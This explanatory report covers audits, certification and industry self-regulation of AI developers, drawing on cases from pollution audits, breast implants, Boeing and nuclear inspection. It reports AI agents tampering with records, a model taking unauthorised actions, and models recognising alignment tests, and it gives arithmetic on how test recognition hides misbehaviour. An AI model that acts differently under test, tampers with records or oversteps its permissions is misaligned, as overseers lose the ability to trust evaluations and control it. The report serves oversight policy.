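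Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

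METR's record suggests that auditors can publicly disagree with friends at the companies they audit. Its view on Anthropic's early warning threshold was unwelcome, as was its evidence that OpenAI's agents had tampered with records. Few people know enough to do this work, and many of them have worked or socialised together for years, so a strict rule on personal ties might leave nobody competent to hire. The objection that auditors lack authority is harder to answer. No law prevents Anthropic from ending METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings.

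How much independence an assessor needs also depends on the purpose. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues in *Assessing AI* (2025) that an assessment is useful when its breadth and the assessor's independence suit what people want to learn from it. Goodfire's role is fine by that test as long as nobody mistakes it for an audit. Goodfire helps OpenAI's researchers find problems, and its closeness to OpenAI probably makes it better at that. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. An assessor meant to reassure the public or inform a regulator needs much more independence from the developer and the power to investigate a problem wherever it leads.

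### What audit laws ask for

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Under SB 315, frontier developers whose revenue passed $500 million the year before will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping, reporting and publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, since earlier state laws relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves.

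Illinois will legally require developers to undergo audits, whereas METR needs a developer's invitation. A developer that ended an Illinois audit early because it disliked the findings would be breaking the law.

Two features weaken the duty. First, it is a compliance audit, so much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer followed a framework it wrote itself. An auditor could correctly report full compliance with a framework that never mentions research tests. Second, the developer hires the auditor, and if several firms qualify, it can pick the least demanding one.

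Brundage and colleagues suggest several defences against this kind of shopping around. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect the accountants of listed companies. That board's findings show why auditors need checking even in a mature profession. In about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the accountants had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion on at least one point. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

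In 2025, California's AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join before carrying out audits required by state law. People could also report misconduct by registered auditors. SB 813, another California bill from that year, proposed that the state recognise private bodies that would set standards and certify developers against them. A register costs little to run, and it lets a developer's critics find out who did the audit and what else they have done. But it improves the quality of audits only if the state investigates complaints and removes auditors from the register for misconduct.

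### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required plants in its most polluting industries to commission a yearly emissions audit from a private firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the state's regulator to try a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

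They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. The other half carried on as before. The new system changed four things at once:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, which was high enough to pay for a proper audit
- engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and measured the pollution again
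- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made up numbers that would pass.

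Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Few studies of any kind of audit can show that the audits reduced harm as well as improving reports.

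The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. A rough calculation shows why the changes probably work best together. Suppose a lenient report makes an AI auditor 30 percentage points more likely to keep a $2 million contract, so leniency is worth $600,000 to the auditor. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and always detects a false report, the penalty must exceed $3 million ($600,000 ÷ 0.2) to make leniency unprofitable. If the state assigns the auditor and the developer has no say in renewal, leniency is worth nothing to the auditor, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

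In Illinois, the audited company still hires its auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could partly change this by collecting the audit fee and passing it on to the auditor, choosing the auditor from a list, or paying another team to repeat a sample of the checks.

Copying the whole scheme would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms able to audit them, while Illinois will have a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen qualified auditors. Assigning auditors at random from so few would sometimes give a developer one that also works for a direct competitor. Safety plans are also harder to recheck than pollution, which two engineers can measure in the same chimney on the same day. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same safety plan was adequate, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either had lied. Rechecking would work best on factual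 questions, such as whether a monitor covered every research test or who approved a restart.

Gujarat also had a regulator that punished the worst polluters when it knew about them, and accurate audits gave it better information. An honest audit report might change nothing if Illinois's attorney general never acted on it.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City has required audits of some AI tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit.

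The main calculation in the audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The audit reports ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a very low one as long as it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

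In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how many employers had complied. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports for 18 employers, fewer than 5% of the total, and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its own tool does. An employer can say that a manager always makes the final choice, and an outsider has no way to check. The absence of a report therefore proves neither compliance nor violation, which is the problem the paper's title refers to. An employer with an embarrassing result also has a reason not to publish it, because the figures could help someone sue for discrimination,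 while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city agency that enforces it had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Illinois should get a far larger share of its audits published than New York has. Its audit requirement depends on a company's revenue and computing power, which are much harder to argue about than the role of a human manager. It also applies to so few companies that officials could easily list them all. New York's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many AI developers will comply.

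The New York law's other weakness was that companies could avoid an audit by deciding that their tool fell outside the law. A similar problem could easily arise in Illinois, where a developer can't avoid the audit but can narrow it by writing a vague or incomplete framework. Someone therefore has to read the results closely enough to notice a gap. New York also shows that companies can satisfy the law with a statistic that doesn't measure what matters. A good impact ratio doesn't show that a hiring tool picks good employees, just as a good score on a standard safety test doesn't show that a developer's research systems are secure.

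### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it appears to be under test, which is a problem even for a well-paid, honest auditor with full access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases in one evaluation.

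The figure makes a good result harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. For example, if a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 96% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one, the auditor would see misbehaviour in 0.08% of tests (2% × 4%). That is one in 1,250 tests, compared with one in 50 real tasks. An auditor who ran 500 tests would probably see no misbehaviour.

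Car makers have exploited this weakness. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and clean their exhaust only during them. American regulators found in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Training that rewards an AI model for behaving well in tests may be enough to teach it what tests look like, even if nobody planned any deception. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

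Auditors have several ways to deal with models that can detect tests, all of which need more access than a customer has. They can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work, though better models may learn to detect those too. They can read the model's raw reasoning for signs that it has detected a test, and treat those results with more caution. Interpretability researchers can look for the internal signals that accompany this detection and try to suppress them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods are promising, but suppressing one signal may disturb others, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

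It is often better to examine what a model has already done. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo is examining whether models have tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use, which it can investigate through records of real work. Records don't show how a model would act in situations it hasn't met, and an auditor can study only the records the company kept. But the July incident came to light through logs of what agents did on real networks.

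Auditors can also test the company's controls, which makes them less reliant on the model's good behaviour. An auditor can stage an attack by a model instructed to misbehave, then check whether the company's monitoring detects it and whether staff respond. This works even if the model can detect the test, as long as the staff who monitor the alerts don't know about it. METR has carried out one exercise to stress-test OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another.

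## What does an AI safety certificate prove, and what legal weight does it carry?

A certificate shows that someone checked a company or product against a published standard and that it passed. This is useful to customers, few of whom will read a 91-page report by an outside investigator. Its value depends on what the standard requires and how thoroughly the certifier checked. In Europe, following certain standards can also strengthen a company's legal position.

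### From standard to certificate

The main AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published in December 2023. To get the certificate, a company hires a certifier, which reads its documents, interviews staff and samples its records. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check certifiers, but unaccredited firms can sell certificates too, so a careful buyer asks who accredited the certifier. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit from the certifier each year.

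To pass, a company has to:

- decide which of its activities the management system covers
- adopt an AI policy and say who is responsible for what
- assess the risks of its AI systems and choose controls for them
- consider how the systems could affect individuals and society
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

The standard also lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. If the company leaves any out, it must explain why.

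A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers, and ISO (2025) published it in July 2025. Under ISO's final draft, a certifier may not advise a client on managing AI or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. It must have insurance in proportion to its clients' revenue. It must also define what its auditors need to know about AI techniques, the law and the client's line of business, and can assemble a team if no single person knows all of this.

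The length of an audit depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. Headcount is a poor guide to danger at an AI developer, where a small research team can build a very capable model, though it is a sensible measure for a bank. The client still chooses and pays its certifier, as polluting plants did under the system that failed in Gujarat. Anyone who wants to check the certifiers' full rules has to buy them from ISO's website for 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025).

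### Why a certified company can have a dangerous model

A 42001 certificate covers how a company works, and the standard sets no pass mark for the models. The company decides how much risk it will accept. Suppose two firms sell chatbots that answer medical questions, and one tolerates a dangerous answer in every 10,000 while the other tolerates one in every 100. Both could in principle pass if each had assessed the risk, set its limit and checked that its chatbot stayed within that limit.

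The company also chooses the certificate's scope, so an accurate certificate can cover the company's public chatbot and leave out its research tests. A certifier that visits once a year will miss most of the models that a fast-moving developer trains between visits.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a 42001 certificate. Eighteen months later, Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions came to light. A company can have a sound process and still have accidents, so this doesn't show that the certifier made a mistake. But customers were wrong if they read the certificate as a promise that Claude would stay within its permissions.

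Product certification has its own rules. A certifier can test a lift's brakes against an agreed figure, but there is no agreed limit on how often a general-purpose model may deceive its users or break into a computer. Until there is one, a certificate could at most show that the model passed certain tests on a certain date.

### Do certified companies have fewer accidents?

No good study has tested whether 42001 certificates make AI safer. The closest evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like 42001, it certified how a company managed safety and set no maximum number of injuries, as a speaker explains on *The Future in Focus*, a podcast by the certifier LRQA. Injuries are easier to count than AI failures, so researchers could check whether certified companies had fewer of them.

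In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They had to separate two explanations for a good safety record at certified sites: safe workplaces might be more likely to apply (*selection*), or certification might make workplaces safer (*improvement*).

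Workplaces that already had fewer injuries were more likely to become certified, which is evidence of selection. A comparison of certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, found that certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

Some made-up figures show why the comparison group matters.

| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
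| Certified workplaces | 50 | 36 |
| Similar workplaces without a certificate | 50 | 45 |
| All workplaces without a certificate | 60 | 54 |

Certification probably cut injuries by 20%. Injuries fell by 10% at similar workplaces that had no certificate, so the certified workplaces would probably have reached 45 without certification. They reached 36, which is 20% lower. Comparing 36 with 54 in the last column would suggest a cut of a third, but that overstates the effect because the certified workplaces were safer to begin with.

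This is encouraging, because a standard that regulated only paperwork seems to have prevented injuries. It also partly counters Krawiec's finding that compliance programmes rarely change conduct. But the method is weaker than an experiment, because companies chose when to seek a certificate and may have made other safety improvements at the same time. Employers also reported their own injury figures.

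An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), supports the same conclusion. It followed 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved relative to expected levels. The gains were larger at companies whose operations were complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. AI development arguably fits that description. But the firms may have improved both sales and safety because they were getting better managers, not because they were certified.

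Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* applies the result of Viswanathan and colleagues to workplace safety systems in general. The company sells certificates for such systems, but the claim is plausible because the successor to the standard they studied works in much the same way. Extending the result to AI is much harder to justify. Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and BP's record before Texas City shows that a company can reduce those and still have a disaster. The study therefore supports using management standards against frequent, visible AI failures, such as a chatbot leaking customers' data, more than against rare disasters.

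### How European law uses standards

The EU's AI Act gives some standards a legal effect that a 42001 certificate lacks. The Act follows the approach Europe has used for decades to regulate toys, lifts and medical devices. The law states in general terms what a product must achieve, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and standards bodies fill in the detail. Before putting the product on the market, the seller goes through a *conformity assessment*, a procedure to show that it meets the law.

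A standard becomes *harmonised* when the European Commission requests it, accepts it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must prove in another way that they meet the requirements.

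The Act applies this procedure to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, if that product already needs an outside check. The second is AI used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, education and biometrics.

For most of the listed uses, the seller does the assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do assessments. A company that sells a facial recognition system may assess it alone if it has followed harmonised standards for all the requirements. Otherwise, it must hire a notified body. AI inside a regulated product goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often already involves one.

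| Evidence | Who checks | What it tells a buyer | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier, usually accredited | The company has a system for managing AI | No presumption of conformity |
| Compliance with EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard | The seller, or a notified body if one is involved | The company manages quality as the Act requires | Presumption of conformity with the quality management duty |
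| CE mark on a hiring tool | The seller | The seller declares that the tool meets the Act | Compulsory before sale |
| Notified body's certificate | The notified body | An outsider accepted the quality system and the technical documents | Compulsory for some biometric systems and products |

The table excludes frontier models because the Act regulates them separately, and their developers don't need a certificate or a conformity assessment before release. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

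### A hiring tool, step by step

An imaginary company with €20 million in annual revenue wants to sell a tool for ranking job applicants. Its obligations start on 2 December 2027, the date for employment systems according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The steps below follow the current law, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the recent changes.

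1. **Classify the tool.** The Act lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. A seller can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only reformats CVs. That exemption isn't available for a tool that builds profiles of people, as this one does.
2. **Set up quality management.** Article 17 requires written procedures for design, testing, handling data, managing risk, keeping records, and dealing with problems after sale. The company follows EN 18286 and gains the presumption of conformity with this article. A small company can keep the system simpler, but it must give the same level of protection.
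3. **Make the tool meet the Act's requirements.** The company checks, for example, whether its training data represent the people who will apply. It also designs the tool so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it, and builds in automatic logs.
4. **Assess conformity.** Staff compare the quality system with Article 17 and the technical documents with the other requirements. They also confirm that the company designed and monitors the tool as the documents describe. No outsider takes part.
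5. **Declare and register.** The company signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool or its documents, and enters the tool in an EU database.
6. **Keep watch.** It monitors how the tool performs for employers, reports serious incidents, and repeats the assessment if it makes a substantial change.

Suppose the tool ranks women lower because it learned from the records of companies that mostly hired men. EN 18286 does not protect the seller from a complaint about this, because the standard covers the quality system, not the data. The procedure may still have helped, since the seller had to look for bias and write down what it found. But nobody outside would see those documents before the first employer used the tool, so a careless search could go unnoticed until then.

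National authorities can demand the documents afterwards and order the company to fix or withdraw the tool. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Small companies face whichever is lower, which would be €600,000 for this company. How well self-assessment works will depend on how often authorities check. New York City, by contrast, requires an outside audit of such tools, but only for bias.

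### Missing standards and later deadlines

The hiring company would have had to comply from August 2026 under the original timetable. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the standards weren't ready and many countries hadn't set up the authorities. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and European Parliament Research.

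| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the rules for notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
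| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a private company sells the first copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. This avoids forcing companies to rebuild old products, but it gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

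The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the AI standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2025 they decided that a draft could skip its final vote if it did well in the earlier consultation. The drafters would then address comments from the consultation in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this rule exceptional and temporary. Companies get a standard sooner under the rule, but they may have to follow one with known faults.

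EN 18286 came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first of a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development in October. If nothing changes by December 2027, the hiring company will have a standard for its quality system but none for its data or risk assessment, and a seller of facial recognition will have to use a notified body.

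In October, the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Even four years is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT had been out for only four years in November 2026.

Another objection is that standards bodies are private organisations, and the experts who have time to sit on their committees often work for large companies. A campaign group complained that the Commission had done too little to make the AI standards process open and balanced. The European Ombudsman closed its inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps, but it asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint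 raises a serious problem, because whoever decides what counts as representative data in a hiring standard will in practice decide part of what the law means.

### Britain's market for assurance

Britain has no general AI law that requires a conformity assessment. Its government has instead tried to develop a market in which companies buy assurance because their customers, investors or insurers want it. In November 2024 the government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country and estimated that they added about £1 billion a year to the economy.

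A government roadmap of September 2025 concluded that the quality of AI assurance services was uneven and hard for buyers to judge. The government considered accrediting the firms that provide them, but decided it was too early while the standards for AI assurance were still immature. It chose to start with individual assurers, and promised to bring together a group of professional bodies and other experts to write a code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need. These could later support a professional register or certificate. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

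Starting with people makes sense because methods in this field go out of date quickly, and a competent assurer can adapt to a new kind of model sooner than a committee can rewrite a standard. Medicine and accountancy also register individuals, but a doctor who loses registration can't legally practise. An AI assurer who broke a voluntary code could keep working for any client still willing to hire them.

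The British approach also leaves the riskiest companies free not to buy assurance. A bank's regulators and auditors may insist on it, but a start-up with an unsafe chatbot and impatient investors may have nobody who does. Europe, by contrast, has created the duties before most of the standards, and it needs notified bodies that understand AI.

### The implants that passed

Europe has relied on notified bodies for risky medical devices since the 1990s, and the worst known failure involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Surgeons implanted them in roughly 300,000 or more women worldwide. A British government review later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands.

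TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was PIP's notified body. It approved the company's quality system and design documents and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and prepare false records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court sent the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

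Fraud was the main cause, but the certifier's checks made the fraud easy. The certifier compared documents with each other, and they described an implant PIP no longer made. A laboratory test of a few implants from a hospital shelf would probably have exposed the switch. Comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold might also have exposed it.

The law did not clearly require either check. In a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. The notified body had to act only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. That rule is weak because a certifier that doesn't look for such evidence is unlikely to find it. French courts took years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland owed the victims anything, and in 2021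 an appeals court in Paris found it negligent.

The EU tightened the supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and replaced the medical device law in 2017. Notified bodies must now visit each maker of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Teams from several countries and the Commission examine the notified bodies. These changes address what went wrong at PIP, but fewer certifiers qualified under the new rules, queues grew, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move older devices to the new system.

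The AI Act borrows much of the improved system for its own notified bodies. The hiring company won't benefit, because it never meets one.

### Boeing's own staff as the regulator's eyes

In the United States, the FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It does this because it could not hire enough engineers to check every part of a modern airliner. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to act as the FAA would. Commercial flying became much safer over decades under this arrangement.

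The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to describe MCAS. If they called it a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to present it outside the company as part of an existing system. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with this plan. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not find out.

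The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA office that supervised about 1,500 such employees had only a few dozen staff.

The Boeing employees with the best access to the facts depended on the company for their pay and promotion, and the FAA officials with legal authority did not know which facts to ask for. The employees understood the aircraft far better than TÜV Rheinland understood PIP's factory, but their knowledge helped only if it reached the FAA.

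Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA now approves each company employee who will act on its behalf and assigns them FAA advisers. Pressuring these employees can lead to a fine. The FAA had already taken over the final inspection and approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019.

The results so far are mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. A month later, an expert review ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to interfere with the employees who represent the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume the final approval of some new aircraft, and the two now do this work in alternate weeks.

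## What can the industry do together, and what makes its rules hold?

Outside a company's own staff, the people best able to judge its safety work usually work for its competitors. Those competitors have a reason to care, because a serious accident at one company can turn the public against all of them. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except near chemical plants, people did not distinguish one company from another.

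Cooperation can also save money. If an AI developer finds that agents can escape through a flaw in widely used software, it can tell its rivals at almost no cost and spare each of them the same search. Joint safety rules are harder to sustain, because each company pays for its own compliance but shares the benefit with everyone else.

### Why companies break rules they support

Suppose two AI developers would each make $100 million from their next model, before counting safety costs and accidents. Following a joint safety rule costs a company $40 million. Each company that skips the rule makes an accident more likely, which costs each of the two companies an average of $30 million in lost customers and new restrictions. The table shows what one company can expect to make.

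| What the company does | Its rival follows the rule | Its rival skips the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | $60 million | $30 million |
| Skips the rule, with no penalty | $70 million | $40 million |
| Skips the rule, with an expected penalty of $20 million | $50 million | $20 million |

Without a penalty, a company makes $10 million more by skipping the rule, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip it and make $40 million each. If both followed it, they would make $60 million each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. An expected penalty of $20 million for skipping the rule makes following it the better choice for a company, whether or not its rival does.

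As with government fines, the actual penalty has to be larger if cheating is hard to detect. If inspectors catch only one cheat in twenty, the penalty has to be $400 million.

A company with more to lose might follow the rule anyway. If fame raised the average cost of its own carelessness to $50 million, it would make $10 million more by complying. King and Lenox found that large and well-known chemical companies were more likely to join their industry's safety programme, but so were companies that polluted more than their peers. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem of *adverse selection*, in which the worst performers have the most to gain from a group's good name.

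Senior employees of several leading AI developers described a similar dilemma in July 2026, when they signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010.

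INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. About a third of them were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. They watched staff handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how the plant corrected its mistakes. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

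INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed all the grades. A chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

Poor grades also cost money. Operators bought property insurance from a mutual company they owned together, which charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might have lost its insurance.

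INPO also had the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can close a plant. From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and a series of letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed until the NRC shut the plant, which it did partly because of the problems INPO had found.

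The commission reports that emergency shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first three decades, and that a measure of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there is no comparison group because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to its independence from its members, but its board consists mainly of their chief executives. The public also can't see INPO's grades.

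INPO also benefited from regulation that limited competition between electricity companies, so they lost little by helping one another. Newer reactor companies have been less willing to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government pilot scheme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another company said it was too early to commit fully. AI developers, which compete for customers and investors, are more like these start-ups than like the electricity companies of 1979.

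### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the required practices, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

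King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other companies. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used data from a government register of toxic releases and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. For each year, they estimated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They then averaged the scores for each company and measured how the averages changed from year to year.

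Members improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind by 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference is easier to see in total toxic releases, where the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the programme began, but only about 2 among members.

This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still appeared to lag on the first measure, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early releases more fully, or campaigners may have put more pressure on non-members. But King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster, which was the purpose of the programme.

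Later research on the years 1988 to 2001 found more mixed results. Membership was estimated to raise a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but to prevent between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary programme may therefore work better against harms that fall on its own members.

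In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. The association itself, the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) that members have cut the most serious category of plant safety events by 24% since 2017, but it doesn't compare them with other companies.

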